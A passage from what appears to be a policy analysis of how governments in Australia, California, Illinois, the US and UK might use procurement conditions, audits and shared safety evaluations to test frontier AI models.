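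The government had set up an Office of AI on 15 July, before it knew of the breach, to "design and legislate" an Australian AI standard. But the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page emphasises copyright and data centres' energy and water use. The breach probably made safety a larger part of the plan and certainly made the plan easier to defend.

#### Conditions on training and on buying

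An Australian parliamentary inquiry proposed that security agencies get early access to new models before the government allows companies to train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would work much like a purchase condition, except that the government would offer permission to train instead of a contract. Developers would have reason to agree if they badly wanted Australian land and electricity, but not if they could build their data centres elsewhere. Those that built elsewhere could still sell the finished models to Australians unless another law prohibited it.

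The inquiry also recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Such experts might have shortened the delay over Medicare, because somebody outside OpenAI's management could have learned of the breach in August.

The announcements of September to November did not change what agencies must ask of AI suppliers. When the government advised agencies on buying frontier models in May, before the breach, it told them that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix basic security weaknesses first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. An agency that follows this advice can more easily turn away a supplier that refuses testing, but it also has less business to offer in return for a test.

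### California and Illinois

On 30 March 2026, a few weeks after the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on how California buys AI. It gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest" because the state may put these certifications into contracts but doesn't have to.

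Suppliers would explain how they guard against illegal content, biased models, and violations of civil rights and free speech, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). The list doesn't include a test for weapons or cyber capabilities. Because a certification is only a document, California would have to check for itself whether the safeguards work.

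The order covers suppliers from anywhere in the country but does not require agencies to revisit existing contracts (Akin Gump, *Executive Order N-5-26*, 2026). A supplier that signed a contract in February could therefore avoid the new certifications until renewal.

California also wants to decide for itself whether to follow federal blacklists. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) says state agencies will review federal procurement designations, and Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* says the state's chief information security officer can bypass them. So California could keep buying Claude even if its own rules would otherwise follow the Pentagon's finding. The order has little direct effect, because the federal designation concerned defence work and did not forbid states to buy from Anthropic.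 But it shows suppliers that other governments need not exclude them because one has.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits by statute, so it would cover a developer that sells chatbots to the public but has no government customers. California's certifications would not affect that developer, because they are a condition of government purchases. A developer can avoid such a condition by not bidding, and the firms with the most to hide are the most likely to do that. However, an auditor who checks a company's procedures may learn less about a model than an evaluator who tests it.

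California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not make them submit to government testing.

A state's purchase conditions might survive if Congress overrides its statutes, because American courts often give a state more freedom when it acts as a buyer than when it regulates. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws on auditing and incident reporting, which could affect the Illinois audits. But in 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct. California would therefore face less legal risk if it tested the model that its own agencies will use than if it demanded a test of everything the developer makes.

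The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector". That fairly describes how a state can protect the people who use its services, but protecting everyone else through the same contracts is a much bigger step.

### How much leverage each buyer has

A Bloomberg Government commentary claims that AI suppliers can't afford to walk away from California, which may be true of a firm that sells mainly to state agencies but is doubtful for a frontier developer. Newsom's office describes California as the world's fourth-largest economy, but a purchase condition covers only the state's own purchases, a small part of that economy, whereas a statute can cover the rest.

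The United States has the largest public workforce of the buyers compared here, after the EU's member states combined. FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results* reports that a new agreement between GSA and OpenAI opens ChatGPT to about 23 million public servants at all levels of government. Britain has around 6 million public employees and Australia about 2.5 million. Many of these people will never use the product, but the numbers give a rough idea of how much each government could offer developers.

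The new agreement also replaces OpenAI's $1 offer with a 50% discount on its charge for each token, the unit of text by which developers bill customers. Heavy use of ChatGPT by officials would mean OpenAI loses significant revenue if an agency suspends it, so GSA could ask for more than it could when the product was almost free.

British purchases are much too small to have the same effect. The £500 million in deals awarded without competition is roughly £215 million a year, shared among many suppliers. Even if Anthropic received all of it, the annual amount would be less than half a percent of the company's reported run rate. *V* in the earlier inequality is therefore tiny, so a British department would have to rely on indirect gains or keep the cost of testing very low.

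UK AISI nevertheless gets access to leading models before release. Developers probably grant it more because UK AISI's experts can find weaknesses before attackers do than because of Britain's buying power. A government that buys little but has good evaluators may therefore get to do more testing than a large buyer that lacks them.

### Accepting one another's test results

If five governments each tested a new model for 30 days, one after another, the last would finish after 150 days. At the illustrative $27 million a day, the 120 days beyond the first test would cost the developer about $3.2 billion. The governments could all test at once, but the developer would then have to support five teams during its busiest month, and small countries would still need evaluators they may not have.

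Governments already have a forum for cooperation. Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* notes that Australia planned to join an international network whose members include Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Members have run joint tests since 2024, and an early exercise found that small differences in method could change a model's score. Members would need to agree on methods before an Australian government contract could sensibly rely on a British test result.

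The Common Criteria, the international computer security scheme that replaced the Orange Book, is a precedent for recognising evaluations across borders. It lets more than 30 countries recognise certificates that other members issue, so a company can have a product evaluated in one country and use the certificate in the rest. But in 2014 the members limited automatic recognition, mostly to evaluations at lower levels of scrutiny and those based on jointly agreed requirements. Governments were less willing to trust one another's work on the most demanding evaluations, which matter most for a model that might help build a weapon.

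A British test result from March may not apply to the version of an AI model that an Australian agency buys in June, or to a product with different filters. For another buyer to use the result, evaluators would have to record the exact model, the safeguards in place and the tests they ran. The buyer could then repeat only the tests affected by any differences, such as tests of how well the filters work in another language.

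Secrecy is a harder obstacle to sharing test results. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, and the US cyber benchmark is classified. Close intelligence allies could share such results, but many purchasing officials could not read them, and a developer's confidentiality agreement with one government might prevent that government from sharing results with another. Developers could solve part of this by agreeing in advance that findings can be shared with any government that buys the model.

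The easiest approach would be for governments to recognise each other's evidence but draw their own conclusions. Australia could accept UK AISI's measurement of how much a model helps a novice chemist, then decide whether that was too much for public use. Australia could try this in its planned law, because Parliament has yet to define "independent evaluation". If the definition included work by trusted foreign institutes, Australia's own evaluators could spend their time on the systems its agencies use.
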